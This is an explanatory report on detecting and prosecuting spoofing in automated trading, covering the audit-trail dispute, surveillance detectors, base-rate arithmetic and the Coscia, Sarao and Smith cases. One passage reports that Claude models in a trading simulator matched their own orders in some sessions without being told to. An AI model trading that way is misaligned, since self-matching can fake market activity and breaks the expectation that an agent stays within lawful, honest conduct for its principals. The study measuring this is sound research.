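Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin could not determine what caused the 2010 crash, partly because they did not have the trading programs' code. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a rule, Regulation Automated Trading, that would have required many automated trading firms to keep a repository of their source code and let the CFTC or the Justice Department inspect it without a subpoena.

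The industry objected strongly. Source code may be a trading firm's most valuable secret, and firms feared that hackers or departing officials would take it from the government. They also argued that the CFTC should not be able to bypass the basic protection of a subpoena. In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise that would require its staff to have either a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners. The opposition continued, and in 2020 the agency withdrew the proposal. It instead adopted general principles requiring exchanges to prevent and manage disruptions from electronic trading.

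Investigators can still subpoena code in a particular case. European authorities can ask a firm to describe its strategies, trading limits and tests, which is less intrusive, but they must then rely on the firm's own account.

The code would show some things that order records cannot, such as whether a program was written to cancel its sell orders as soon as the price came within two steps of them. An investigator would also need the version and settings in use that day, since changing one number can make a cautious program aggressive. Even then, the rule would not reveal its purpose, because a market maker might write the same one to avoid trading at an outdated price.

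### Objections to the audit trail

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Building the system cost $518 million, though the estimate was at most $65 million, according to the law firm Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*. Much of the increase came from growth in the trading data that the database has to store and process. The median daily number of options quotes grew from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

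Brokers also blame the way the exchanges run it. The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, jointly own the system and vote on its budget. Brokers have no vote, although they had to pay two-thirds of the cost under the SEC's funding plan. FINRA has also objected to the voting, because four groups of related exchanges hold 21 of the 27 votes.

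Defenders reply that investigating with poor records also costs money. Before the audit trail, regulators had to convert records from different sources into one format and match them, sometimes without a common field to match on. In a June letter, FINRA (2026) called the audit trail's role "essential" and said that it benefited both investors and the industry. FINRA has an interest in the outcome because its subsidiary runs the database for the exchanges, but its account of the earlier difficulties agrees with what SEC staff had to do in 2010.

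Critics object on privacy grounds that the government should not collect everyone's trades when it suspects no one. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argued that storing personal details violated the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. Its president called the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail*).

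The SEC gradually gave up requiring personal details. It dropped social security numbers in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended this to foreigners and companies and allowed the exchanges to delete the details they already held. Only regulatory staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may search the remaining data. They may use it only for surveillance and regulation, and the system logs their activity. The SEC has nevertheless asked the public how to stop an official from using the data to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". The competitive risk is real because most of the exchanges are for-profit businesses.

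Regulators' files still contain investors' names, even though the audit trail no longer does. Regulators will now make more requests through blue sheets, and FIF told the SEC that one response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers alongside the trades. The audit trail had always stored such details separately from transactions. The new arrangement may well be less secure for investors whose trades interest a regulator, but it protects the much larger number whom no regulator ever asks about, and that probably matters more.

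### The fight over who pays

The legal dispute has mostly been about money. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that charged one-third of the costs to the exchanges and FINRA, one-third to buyers' brokers and one-third to sellers' brokers. The American Securities Association sued, and on 25 July 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit struck the plan down.

The court faulted the SEC for not explaining why it let the exchanges pass their third of the costs on to brokers, who could then end up paying everything. As Sidley notes, sharing the costs was supposed to give the exchanges a reason to keep them down. The court also faulted the SEC for relying on an economic analysis from 2016 although the real costs were by then known. It did not decide whether the audit trail itself was lawful. A separate class action in Texas raises that question, but the judge put the case on hold while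 the SEC reviewed the system.

On 30 September 2025 the SEC let the exchanges cut costs by linking orders more slowly, doing less work on late reports, offering regulators a weaker search tool and storing less data. These and other savings helped bring the audit trail's 2026 budget down to about $156 million. Some of the changes make investigations harder. They let exchanges delete data after five years, and in March 2026 the SEC shortened this to three. US authorities charged Navinder Sarao almost five years after the flash crash. If he had layered orders in shares rather than futures, and the three-year limit had applied, all his orders from that day might have been deleted from the audit trail by then.

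The court's ruling took effect on 1 December 2025. By then the exchanges had stopped sending bills to brokers, and they kept the system running from its reserves. The company that manages the audit trail warned that the exchanges might not lend it more once the reserves ran out. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026), issued on 16 March, restored the three-way split, but only for bills sent to brokers by 31 March 2028. This time the exchanges may not create a new fee that directly passes their share on to brokers.

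Eight days later, the American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities returned to the same court. They asked on 2 April for a stay of the order and filed their main arguments on 21 May. The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), a trade group for brokers, banks and asset managers, supported them. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) argues that brokers could still have to pay all the costs, and would probably not get their money back if the court later ruled in their favour. On the first point, the SEC answers that exchanges may recover regulatory costs through their ordinary fees, as the law allows, but must show that any increase is reasonable. This explanation is better than the one it gave in 2023, but brokers could still bear much the same cost, only more slowly.

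In April 2026 the SEC was reconsidering the whole audit trail and asked the public a list of questions, including whether to abolish it. It received hundreds of comments, and few of the large firms and exchanges wanted abolition. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA asked instead for the SEC to run the system with money from Congress, so that the SEC, as the main user of the data, would also have to justify the system's cost.

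The SEC proposed almost exactly this on 20 November 2026. It would rescind the 2012 rule and own the system, and brokers and exchanges would send it substantially the same data as now. SIFMA (2026) and the American Securities Association support the proposal. The exchange operators Nasdaq and Cboe want assurance that exchanges will keep equal access to the data, according to Legis1. Putting the SEC in charge would not settle every privacy concern, since Randall also reports a recent lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data.

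The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, and the SEC has not set a date for a final rule. Until one takes effect, the exchanges remain responsible for the audit trail, and even then Congress would have to provide the money. If that does not happen by the end of March 2028, there will again be no way to bill the brokers who are supposed to pay for most of the system.

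## How are suspicious patterns found among billions of orders?

An audit trail records honest and manipulative orders in the same way, so regulators need a way to choose which ones to examine. FINRA runs hundreds of surveillance algorithms over as many as 600 billion transactions a day, according to its *Our World-Class Platforms Analyze Data, Expose Fraud, Protect Investors*. When an algorithm finds a pattern that resembles manipulation, it raises an alert. Analysts then check whether the trading has an innocent explanation, and investigators pursue a small number of the alerts that remain.

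### The signs of spoofing

Exchanges' surveillance systems are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check how well they work (*An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals*, 2026). In *TradeGauntlet* (2026), Nandi, Bose and colleagues published the exact rules they used in a simulated market. One rule covers a single deceptive order. The table applies it to Firm A, which in the earlier example bought 200 shares at $10.00 while offering to sell 4,500, then cancelled the offer.

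| Signal | Condition for an alert | Firm A's offer at $10.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least 3 times the quantity waiting at the best prices | 7.5 times |
| Distance from the best offer | At most 3 price steps | 1 step |
| Time before cancellation | At most 180 seconds | 0.009 seconds |
| Share filled before cancellation | Less than 10% | None |
| Trade on the opposite side | While the order is waiting | Bought 200 shares |

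The rule compares an order's size with the average of the quantities at the best bid and the best offer, excluding the trader's own orders. In the example, that average is 200 shares, so an order for 1,500 is 7.5 times as large.

The rule requires all five conditions together because each one also fits many honest orders. A pension fund may offer far more shares than are waiting at the best price. Market makers cancel orders within a fraction of a second when news arrives. The trade on the opposite side is the strongest signal, since that is how a spoofer profits, but market makers also trade on both sides all day.

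An analyst can also compare an order with that trader's usual orders. An offer of 1,500 shares would be routine for the pension fund, but it would stand out from Firm A if the firm's other orders were usually for about 200.

A rule about single orders can miss layering if each order is small. Nandi and colleagues therefore added a rule for orders at three or more different prices, whatever their size, and another that adds up the orders near the best price. Firm A would set off all three rules.

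FINRA's monthly *Potential Manipulation Report* shows brokers the alerts that their own trading has raised. It covers layering and "quote spoofing", in which the deceptive order improves the best price instead of waiting behind it. Suppose the best offer is $10.02 and a trader who wants to buy offers a few shares at $10.01. Other sellers match the new price. The trader then cancels the offer and buys from them at $10.01, a cent less than before. The deceptive order can be small, so a rule that required an unusually large one would miss it.

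Any of these patterns could occur once by coincidence, so repetition matters. In 2011 Alan Jukes, a surveillance analyst at the Intercontinental Exchange's European market, noticed that one trader was setting off hundreds of alerts a day in crude oil futures, according to WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases*.

Analysts can easily explain an alert from a fixed rule, but they can't tell from the alert what the trader was trying to do. Nandi and colleagues also had two of Anthropic's Claude models trade in their simulator, with ordinary instructions to buy cheaply or to act as a market maker. The models set off alerts in 15 of 1,680 sessions, all for self-matches, in which a model's new order traded against its own earlier one. When no safeguard blocked such orders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched its own orders in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, and in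 2 of 30 when the instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Traders sometimes use self-matches to fake activity, but the models' instructions gave them no reason to do so.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Machine-learning detectors can combine many weak signals without a fixed threshold for each. Automated searches in the *TradeGauntlet* simulator found trading schedules that set off none of the fixed rules. A machine-learning detector caught all 2,400 test sessions that used these schedules, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large market maker that was trading honestly.

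Researchers need labels to train or test such a detector, recording whether each example was manipulation. Regulators have confirmed few cases, so most researchers create their own labels by simulating manipulation or inserting it into real data. Others base labels on dates from enforcement cases. Companies can also use their analysts' decisions about earlier alerts, as one team did in a 2024 trial described in *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial markets. A detector trained on analysts' decisions may learn to dismiss whatever the analysts wrongly dismissed.

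*Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* used Nasdaq order books for Cisco, Tesla and Intel from one day in January 2015, with artificial spoofing added. In each artificial episode, 10 to 15 deceptive orders appear on one side of the book. A genuine order on the other side trades 10 to 20 milliseconds after the first of them arrives, and the deceptive orders disappear 100 to 500 milliseconds later.

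The detector works in two stages. A neural network learns to compress a short sequence of order-book events into a list of numbers from which it can rebuild the sequence. It is also trained to make the numbers for normal sequences very different from those for spoofed ones. A second program learns which numbers normal trading produces and flags anything outside that range. The best version caught 95% of the manipulated orders, and 40% of its alerts were correct. A simpler version, trained without labelled examples of spoofing, caught 73%, and 24% of its alerts were correct.

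These results probably overstate how well the detector works, because the spoofing in the test followed the same recipe as the spoofing in the training data. Real spoofers may behave differently. The researchers chose a day with no reported manipulation, but if anyone spoofed those shares that day without being caught, the detector learned to treat that spoofing as normal.

Chen and Hybinette (2026), in *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution*, instead took their labels from India's securities regulator. In a provisional and contested order, the regulator had identified 18 days on which it believed that the trading firm Jane Street manipulated an index of bank shares to profit from options. On most of these days, the firm allegedly pushed the index up and then let it fall. Few other studies test a detector against dates that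 a regulator has identified, although the alleged conduct here is not spoofing.

The detector used minute-by-minute data on option prices, expected volatility, and how quickly each option's sensitivity to the index was changing. Chen and Hybinette trained it on data from 2022, which included none of the days the regulator had identified, set its thresholds on 2023 data, and tested it on 2024 data. It raised alerts on 41 of the 209 trading days tested, including all ten on the regulator's list, so 24% of its alerts matched the list. A variant that compared each day with others of similar volatility raised 26 alerts but missed three of the ten days.

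Some of the other 31 alerts may also have been correct. The regulator had closely examined only the 30 most profitable days, so it could have missed manipulation that earned less. Chen and Hybinette found that much the same mix of signals drove the confirmed and unconfirmed alerts, but they concede that with only three signals, extreme days might typically look this similar. The two highest-scoring unconfirmed days were 4 and 5 June 2024, when India's election results were moving the market, and this explains the high scores at least as well as manipulation does.

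Detectors may also fail when used in a different market. Chen and Hybinette tested the same idea on two thinly traded US shares, using dates from an SEC complaint. The speed of price changes was almost useless there because sudden jumps were common anyway. A score based on the shape of the move, a rise over ten minutes followed by a fall within five, worked better. It ranked a day of alleged manipulation above another day 91% of the time for one share and 81% for the other.

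### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a surveillance system examines 10 million order sequences in a day and 100 of them are spoofing. The detector catches 99% of the spoofing and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. It raises 99 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts are correct. In general,

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

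where $p$ is the proportion of sequences that are spoofing, $d$ is the proportion of spoofing that the detector catches, and $f$ is the proportion of other sequences that it wrongly flags. Here $p$ is one in 100,000, which is far smaller than $f$, so false alerts swamp the correct ones. Catching every spoofer would hardly change the result. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share of correct alerts to 9%.

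The same formula explains why a detector's published accuracy may not carry over to a real market. In the Nasdaq study, 5% of the test orders were manipulated. Given that proportion, the results imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 7.5% of normal orders. At that rate, 10 million sequences would produce about 750,000 false alerts, and only one alert in about 8,000 would be correct. The researchers deliberately treated missed spoofing as far worse than a false alarm. A stricter setting would produce fewer alerts but miss more spoofing.

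Checking for repeated alerts across days can make the list far more accurate. Suppose the 10 million daily sequences come from 100,000 accounts with 100 sequences each, and 100 of these accounts spoof once a day. An honest account then has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alert each day. If false alerts are independent from day to day, few honest accounts will have one every day for several days, so analysts can look for accounts that do.

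| Days in a row with an alert | Honest accounts | Spoofing accounts | Share that are spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 9,500 | 99 | 1% |
| 2 | about 900 | 98 | 10% |
| 3 | 86 | 97 | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 96 | 99% |

In practice, false alerts are not independent. A market maker whose strategy resembles spoofing will set off the detector every day for the same reason. If there were 500 such firms, the five-day list would contain about 600 accounts, and only 16% of them would be spoofing. Requiring repeated alerts removes chance false alerts from the list, but analysts still have to distinguish spoofers from honest firms with unusual strategies. Waiting also lets a spoofer continue for several days, and someone who spoofs only occasionally never makes the list.

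FINRA has nevertheless criticised brokers for ignoring patterns across several days, customers or types of alert in their reviews. It has also found that some firms did not review their alerts in time or assign enough staff to the work.

### Manipulation across accounts, markets and products

If one account places the deceptive orders and another makes the profitable trade, neither account alone shows the full pattern. FINRA therefore has separate "relationship" alerts for two market participants who seem to be working together. The monthly report identifies the other participant only by a number, which stays the same from month to month, so a broker can see whether the same participant keeps appearing.

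Searching for pairs of accounts makes the base-rate problem worse. The 100,000 accounts in the example form about five billion possible pairs, and by chance many of these will seem coordinated. Investigators can narrow the search if they already know which accounts share an owner or an address.

A trader can also place deceptive orders on one exchange and profit on another, so each exchange's own surveillance would cover only half of the scheme. FINRA's alerts cover many US share markets together. Schemes that use different products are harder to detect. For example, a trader might move a share's price to profit from options on it, which FINRA advises brokers to watch for. The FCA held its 2024 trial partly because manipulation across markets was hard to detect with traditional rules. It gave nine teams a terabyte of market data with identities disguised.

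In August 2025, the CFTC announced that it was replacing a surveillance system from the 1990s, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology* (2025). Caroline Pham, then the CFTC's acting chair, said the new system would give the agency automated alerts and cross-market analysis "for the first time", as The TRADE's *CFTC and Nasdaq partner to provide advanced surveillance capabilities* reported.

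Some manipulation leaves almost no trace in prices because its purpose is to stop them from moving. On 10 July 2024, one of the days in the Indian case, the bank index barely moved in the final hour of trading. Chen and Hybinette's main detector flagged the day, but several other detectors missed it. The regulator's records, which identified the traders, showed that the firm accounted for more than 35% of all trading in futures on the index's member companies during that hour.

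### Reports from people

Firms in the UK must report suspicious trading to the FCA, which received 3,806 such reports in 2025. Of these, 679 concerned market manipulation and nearly all the others concerned insider dealing. The FCA also received 302 separate reports called market observations, nearly 200 of which concerned manipulation (Financial Institutions News, 2026).

The FCA aims to decide within 30 days whether to close a report or open a preliminary review. It had 71 such reviews open on 30 September 2025, according to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). Reports closed in 2024 took an average of 80 days.

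Whistleblowers can provide information that isn't in order data, such as who controls a second account or why a trader wanted a particular program. A whistleblower helped the authorities in the case against Navinder Sarao. The CFTC received 1,697 tips, complaints and referrals in the 2025 fiscal year, and whistleblowers were involved in 30% of its open investigations (Schmitt, 2026, *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*). These figures cover all kinds of misconduct, and cryptocurrency fraud was the most common complaint.

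Under US law, a whistleblower whose information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The CFTC has a similar programme, but Schmitt reports that it approved only two awards in fiscal 2025, worth $4.6 million in total, down from $42 million for 12 people the year before.

Tips can be mistaken or malicious, but they make automated alerts more useful by narrowing down which accounts to investigate. In the example with 100,000 accounts, an account with an alert on one day has about a 1% chance of belonging to a spoofer. If one tip in ten is correct, a reported account has a 10% chance of belonging to a spoofer before any alert, and the same alert raises that chance to about 54%.

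## How do prosecutors prove that an automated order was never meant to trade?

An alert or a tip can lead investigators to an account whose orders look like spoofing. The US Congress made spoofing an offence in 2010, as part of the Dodd-Frank Act. To convict the trader, prosecutors have to prove that the trader already intended to cancel the order when placing it. Someone who hoped to sell and changed their mind a millisecond later is innocent.

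Spoofing carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The CFTC can also sue for financial penalties, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Prosecutors usually charge fraud as well, because it carries longer sentences and covers trading from before July 2011, when the spoofing ban took effect. To convict a trader of fraud, they must prove that the trader meant to deceive others in the market.

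### A program built to avoid trades

Michael Coscia's conviction was the first for spoofing in a US federal court. In August 2011 Coscia, a futures trader, started using two programs he had commissioned, Flash Trader and Quote Trader. Over ten weeks he ran the same routine tens of thousands of times. Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion for the appeal court, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), gives an example from copper futures. The prices below are in the exchange's units, in which the smallest step is 5.

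| Stage | Small order | Large orders on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | The price rises and he sells 5 at 32755 |
| Buying | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 in total, at 32770, then 32765 | The price falls and he buys 5 at 32750 |

Coscia's programs cancelled the large orders as soon as the small ones had traded. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second and gained him one price step on five contracts. He placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, a few tens of dollars at a time.

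Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, told the jury that Coscia had asked for something that worked "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. Park understood that Coscia wanted other firms' algorithms to react. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or when one of them partly filled, or when the small order filled completely.

The rule about partial fills is the hardest to explain innocently. Someone who wants to buy 50 contracts and gets two normally still wants the other 48. A cautious trader might cancel the rest for fear that whoever sold the two knows something, but Coscia's programs applied the rule only to the large orders. When the CFTC asked him about the difference before trial, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said he had wanted to limit his risk and had thought this was common sense. Large orders are riskier,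 but a trader who worries about their size can place smaller ones.

The trading records agreed with Park's account. Prosecutors used figures from CME and from the Intercontinental Exchange, where Coscia ran the same programs.

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fill rate at CME | 0.08% | 35.61% for his small orders |
| Fill rate at the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% for his small orders |
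| Share left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Comparing Coscia's large orders with his own small ones is most useful, because it rules out any explanation that applies to both. If he had cancelled so often because prices were moving quickly or his programs were fast, he would have cancelled the small orders at a similar rate. Distance from the market doesn't explain the gap either, since in the copper example the large orders came within one to three steps of the small ones. John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia's average order was about 16 times as large as his average trade, while the ratio for other traders ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

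Investigators also had to show that these orders were Coscia's. The two sides agreed on which operator labels, or Tag 50s, belonged to him and his staff, and the prosecution's analysts used those labels to collect his orders. Trading on the exchanges is anonymous, so the firms that lost money to him could not have identified him from their own records.

The jury convicted Coscia on every count, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. At the appeal hearing, Ripple pointed to Park's testimony as critical evidence of intent, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Govt Crackdown* (2017). Loeb & Loeb's *Commodities Fraud Opinion Sweeps More Broadly than “Spoofing” Cases* recounts that another judge, Ilana Rovner, asked why the government wasn't simply punishing him for "building a better mousetrap". She had a point, because his programs made money from the predictable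 reactions of other firms' algorithms, and exploiting a competitor's bad algorithm is legal. But Coscia provoked those reactions with orders he did not want to trade, and the court upheld his conviction in August 2017.

### How investigators found Sarao

The exchange CME contacted Navinder Sarao in March 2009, long before his arrest, about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened, according to Business Insider's *The trader allegedly connected to the 2010 'Flash Crash'*. In a letter dated 6 May 2010, the day of the flash crash, CME told him that it expected traders to enter such orders in good faith. Later that month Sarao wrote to his broker that he had called the exchange "and told em to kiss my ass".

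Nobody charged him until 2015. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* explains that academic researchers pointed to an imbalance of orders soon after the crash but could not find out who was behind it, because the law bars the CFTC from disclosing Tag 50 data. It also argues that regulators were too satisfied with their explanation about a mutual fund to look for another. The case began when a whistleblower gave the CFTC his own analysis of market data. His law firm, Hagens Berman, says he had spent hundreds of hours on it.

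Once investigators had a suspect, they could obtain his emails. The CFTC alleged that in June 2009 Sarao asked his broker for help programming a "cancel if close function", which would cancel an order if the market approached it. He soon sent a longer list of requests to the company that made his trading software. He wanted to enter several orders at different prices with one click and to choose how far from the market they would be. He also wanted the program to cancel an order if too few other orders were ahead of it. If someone bought two contracts from an order for 500, he wanted it to cancel the other 498 immediately, much as Coscia's programs did.

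In November 2009 Sarao thanked the company and wrote that whenever he switched the program on, it placed sell orders three, four, five and six prices above the best offer. He also asked for the code so that he could create new versions. In 2011 he approached another programmer, whom prosecutors later put on trial.

A waiting sell order can trade only if the best offer rises to its price. Sarao's program moved its orders up whenever the best offer rose, typically in less than half a second, so they could trade only if the price jumped several steps before the program reacted. Each feature he requested by email might have an innocent use, but together they left the orders almost no chance of trading.

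The CFTC compared his layered orders with other traders' E-mini orders on 12 days that it had chosen as examples.

| Average or share | Sarao's layered orders | Other traders' orders |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 504 contracts | 7 contracts |
| Modifications per order | 161 | Fewer than 1 |
| Cancelled without any trade | Over 99% | Under 49% of similarly sized orders |

The difference in size shows only that Sarao placed very large orders, which pension funds also do. An honest program that follows the market might also modify its orders constantly. The cancellation figures are better evidence because they compare him with people whose orders were about as large as his. However, the CFTC chose which days to include, which weakens the comparison.

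### One day of layering

On 4 May 2010, two days before the crash, Sarao switched the program on 31 times. At 11:00:36 a.m. Chicago time, when the best offer was 1172.50, it placed four sell orders within two-thousandths of a second. The orders were for 600 contracts each, at 1173.25, 1173.50, 1173.75 and 1174.00. The lowest was three steps of 0.25 above the best offer.

Over the next twelve minutes the program modified each order 152 times, about once every five seconds, to keep all of them at least three steps from the best offer. At 11:12:38 it cancelled the orders, which were worth more than $140 million, before any of the contracts had sold.

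In the three hours and twenty minutes it was on that day, the program placed 141 orders for 83,900 contracts, modified them 12,693 times and cancelled them all. Sarao meanwhile bought 65,015 contracts and sold the same number, which made him the day's fifth-largest E-mini trader. He made $876,823, or about $13.50 for each contract he bought and sold, slightly more than the $12.50 that one price step is worth. He needed only small price moves, as long as he could trade often enough.

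The profit does not prove that the layered orders moved the price, since a skilled trader might have made the same money on a volatile day without them. That mattered because the spoofing ban had not yet taken effect on this date, so the CFTC had to treat the trading as manipulation or attempted manipulation and prove that Sarao had moved the price or tried to.

The criminal spoofing charge instead concerned 10 March 2014. At 9:34 a.m. Chicago time that day, Sarao placed five orders to sell 300 contracts each, four to eight steps above the best offer. He cancelled them at about 11:00, almost an hour and a half later, whereas Coscia's large orders usually disappeared within a second. The *TradeGauntlet* rule for single deceptive orders would have missed Sarao's orders, because it covers only orders within three steps of the best price that disappear within three minutes. An order that isn't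 meant to trade can stay open for a long time if a program keeps moving it away from the best price.

### The plea and the sentence

Britain extradited Sarao on 7 November 2016. Two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. He admitted that when he placed the March 2014 orders, he intended to cancel them. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) records that he switched on the layering program about 3,653 times, which produced 19,888 orders. In May 2014 he had told the FCA that he "rarely" placed orders of this kind.

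Sarao also admitted to using a "back of queue" function. Whenever someone joined the queue behind him, the function added one contract to his order, and the exchange moved the enlarged order to the back. This let him place large orders at the best price, where everybody would notice them, with little risk that they would fill. A trader who wants to trade tries to keep an early place in the queue at each price, so it is hard to think of an honest reason to keep giving that place up.

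Sarao agreed that four techniques, two automated and two manual, had earned him at least $12.9 million. His total trading profit was about $40 million, so either most of it did not come from these orders or the government did not trace it to them. The plea also covered his orders on the day of the crash, but it did not settle whether they had helped cause it.

When Sarao pleaded guilty, he faced an expected 78 to 97 months in prison (Fortune (2016)). In January 2020 he received a year of home detention instead (Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)). He had already spent four months in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked for no more prison time, citing his cooperation, his autism diagnosis and the loss of most of his money to fraudsters (Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader*). Sarao had shown investigators videos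 of his trading and taught them how to recognise spoofing in the order book. The government reprogrammed its detection software using what he told investigators, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

### Which evidence proves what

The strongest evidence of intent is usually an instruction written before the trading began, because the trader did not yet have a reason to invent an excuse. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how directly they show purpose.

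| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the programmer | What the trader wanted the orders to do | Whether the finished program did it |
| Code and settings | What the program would do in each situation | Why anyone wanted those rules |
| Testimony | Reasons that nobody wrote down | Whether the witness is honest and correct |
| Order statistics | What happened, and how unusual it was | Which purpose produced the pattern |

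Prosecutors need several kinds of evidence together. Sarao explained the purpose of his program in emails, and the order data show that it ran as he had asked. Unlike emails or order data, code can show what a program would have done in situations that never arose. For example, if an order never partly filled, the trading record cannot show whether the program would have cancelled the rest after a partial fill.

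Private notes can reveal intent as clearly as instructions. In June 2026 Mingran Wang, a fund manager in California, pleaded guilty to securities fraud over more than 3,000 instances of spoofing in thinly traded shares. Investigators found notes on his computer saying that the "most important thing is to hide" and that he should randomise his pattern as much as possible, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm. He had also planned to claim that he didn't know what spoofing was. Wang placed the deceptive orders through one broker and made his real trades through another, often in his wife's name. These precautions would have weakened a purely statistical case, but together with his notes they became evidence against him. According to the SEC (2026), he also told investigators that he had tried "to walk the price up".

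When people enter orders by hand, there is no code to examine. Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak traded precious metals futures manually at JPMorgan until 2016. Judge Kirsch's ruling on their appeal, *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), is the most important recent ruling on spoofing, and lawyers usually call it *United States v. Smith*. In the evidence Kirsch described, Smith's suspected spoof orders in 100 episodes had a fill rate of 0.18%, compared with 79.11% for his genuine orders. Nowak's rates were 0.22% and 90.11%.

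The government had identified those episodes for trial, and episodes selected because they look like spoofing will have low fill rates. But a finance expert testified that the two men's other trading showed the same pattern. Three former colleagues, who had admitted to spoofing, explained what it was for. One said the defendants had taught him to spoof, and another said he had seen Smith throw his glasses at the screen when somebody traded with one of Smith's spoof orders. Nowak had coached a colleague before a compliance review by saying, "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade."

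The colleagues were cooperating with the authorities, which gave them a reason to say what prosecutors wanted to hear. Smith's anger is more persuasive than their opinions about his intent, because a trader who wants to sell does not normally mind finding a buyer. In an automated case, investigators can look for similar evidence in the code, such as a rule that cancels the rest of an order as soon as part of it trades.

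Statistics make a weaker case without supporting documents or insiders. In 2023 the CFTC sued the energy trading firm Logista Advisors and its chief executive, alleging hundreds of spoof trades in oil and gas futures. The suspected orders averaged more than 80% of the contracts waiting at their price. The defendants replied that the agency's documents did not support its theory, that it relied mainly on an economist who had never traded commodity futures, and that other traders' orders looked the same. In December 2025 the CFTC agreed to drop the case permanently, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm* (2025). No judge had ruled on the defendants' arguments, so the dismissal does not show that statistics alone can never prove spoofing.

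### "The orders could have traded"

Coscia's main defence was that his large orders were real. Anyone could trade against them while they were open, and some did, in thousands of transactions. He cited a 2009 case in which a judge found that bids for propane were not misleading because the defendants were willing and able to honour them.

Ripple answered that Coscia's orders were deceptive because he intended to cancel them when he placed them. The propane traders, by contrast, had not built a program to keep their own bids from being filled. A few of Coscia's large orders filled by accident, but that did not change his plan to cancel them.

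Smith and Nowak made a related argument against their fraud convictions, claiming that nobody had lied to their counterparties about the bargain because they got the contracts they had agreed to buy or sell, at the agreed price. Kirsch rejected this, relying on Kousisis v. United States, a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 2025, which held that using a material falsehood to trick someone into a contract can be fraud even if the victim suffers no economic loss.

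A spoofer's order contains only a price, a quantity and other terms, all of them true. The court ruled that the order is still deceptive because it implies a wish to trade, which the spoofer doesn't have. CME's rules required every order to represent a real intent to buy or sell. Lawyers at Quinn Emanuel, a firm that defends such cases, call the ruling "oversimplistic", since a spoofer has to honour any order that somebody accepts. That obligation is real, but other traders also use the order book to judge how much people want to buy and sell, and a spoofer's order misleads them about this despite the obligation.

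### "Fast traders cancel almost everything"

Coscia also told the court that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing in the law distinguished his intent from theirs. Ripple replied that prosecutors can charge only people who intended to cancel when they placed the order. He contrasted spoofing with legitimate orders that traders set to cancel automatically. A "fill-or-kill" order, for example, is canceled unless it trades in full at once, but the trader hopes it will trade.

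That reply protects honest traders in principle, but juries must still distinguish them from traders who never meant their orders to trade, and a cancellation rate alone will not help much. If almost everyone cancels 98% of their orders, a trader who cancels 99% hardly stands out. Coscia stood out because he cancelled nearly all his large orders while letting many of his small ones trade.

### "I would have traded if someone had hit the order first"

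Smith and Nowak argued that prosecutors had proved, at most, a conditional intent to cancel. By their account, they planned to cancel a large order only if the order on the other side filled first, and until then they were willing to let both orders fill.

Kirsch noted that the trial judge had already accepted the defendants' definition and told the jury to convict only if they had an unconditional purpose to cancel the entire order. The jury convicted them anyway. Kirsch added that someone with a conditional intent to trade does not have the intent to cancel, so the word "unconditional" adds nothing to the legal test. Spoofing involves keeping the large order open until the genuine one fills.

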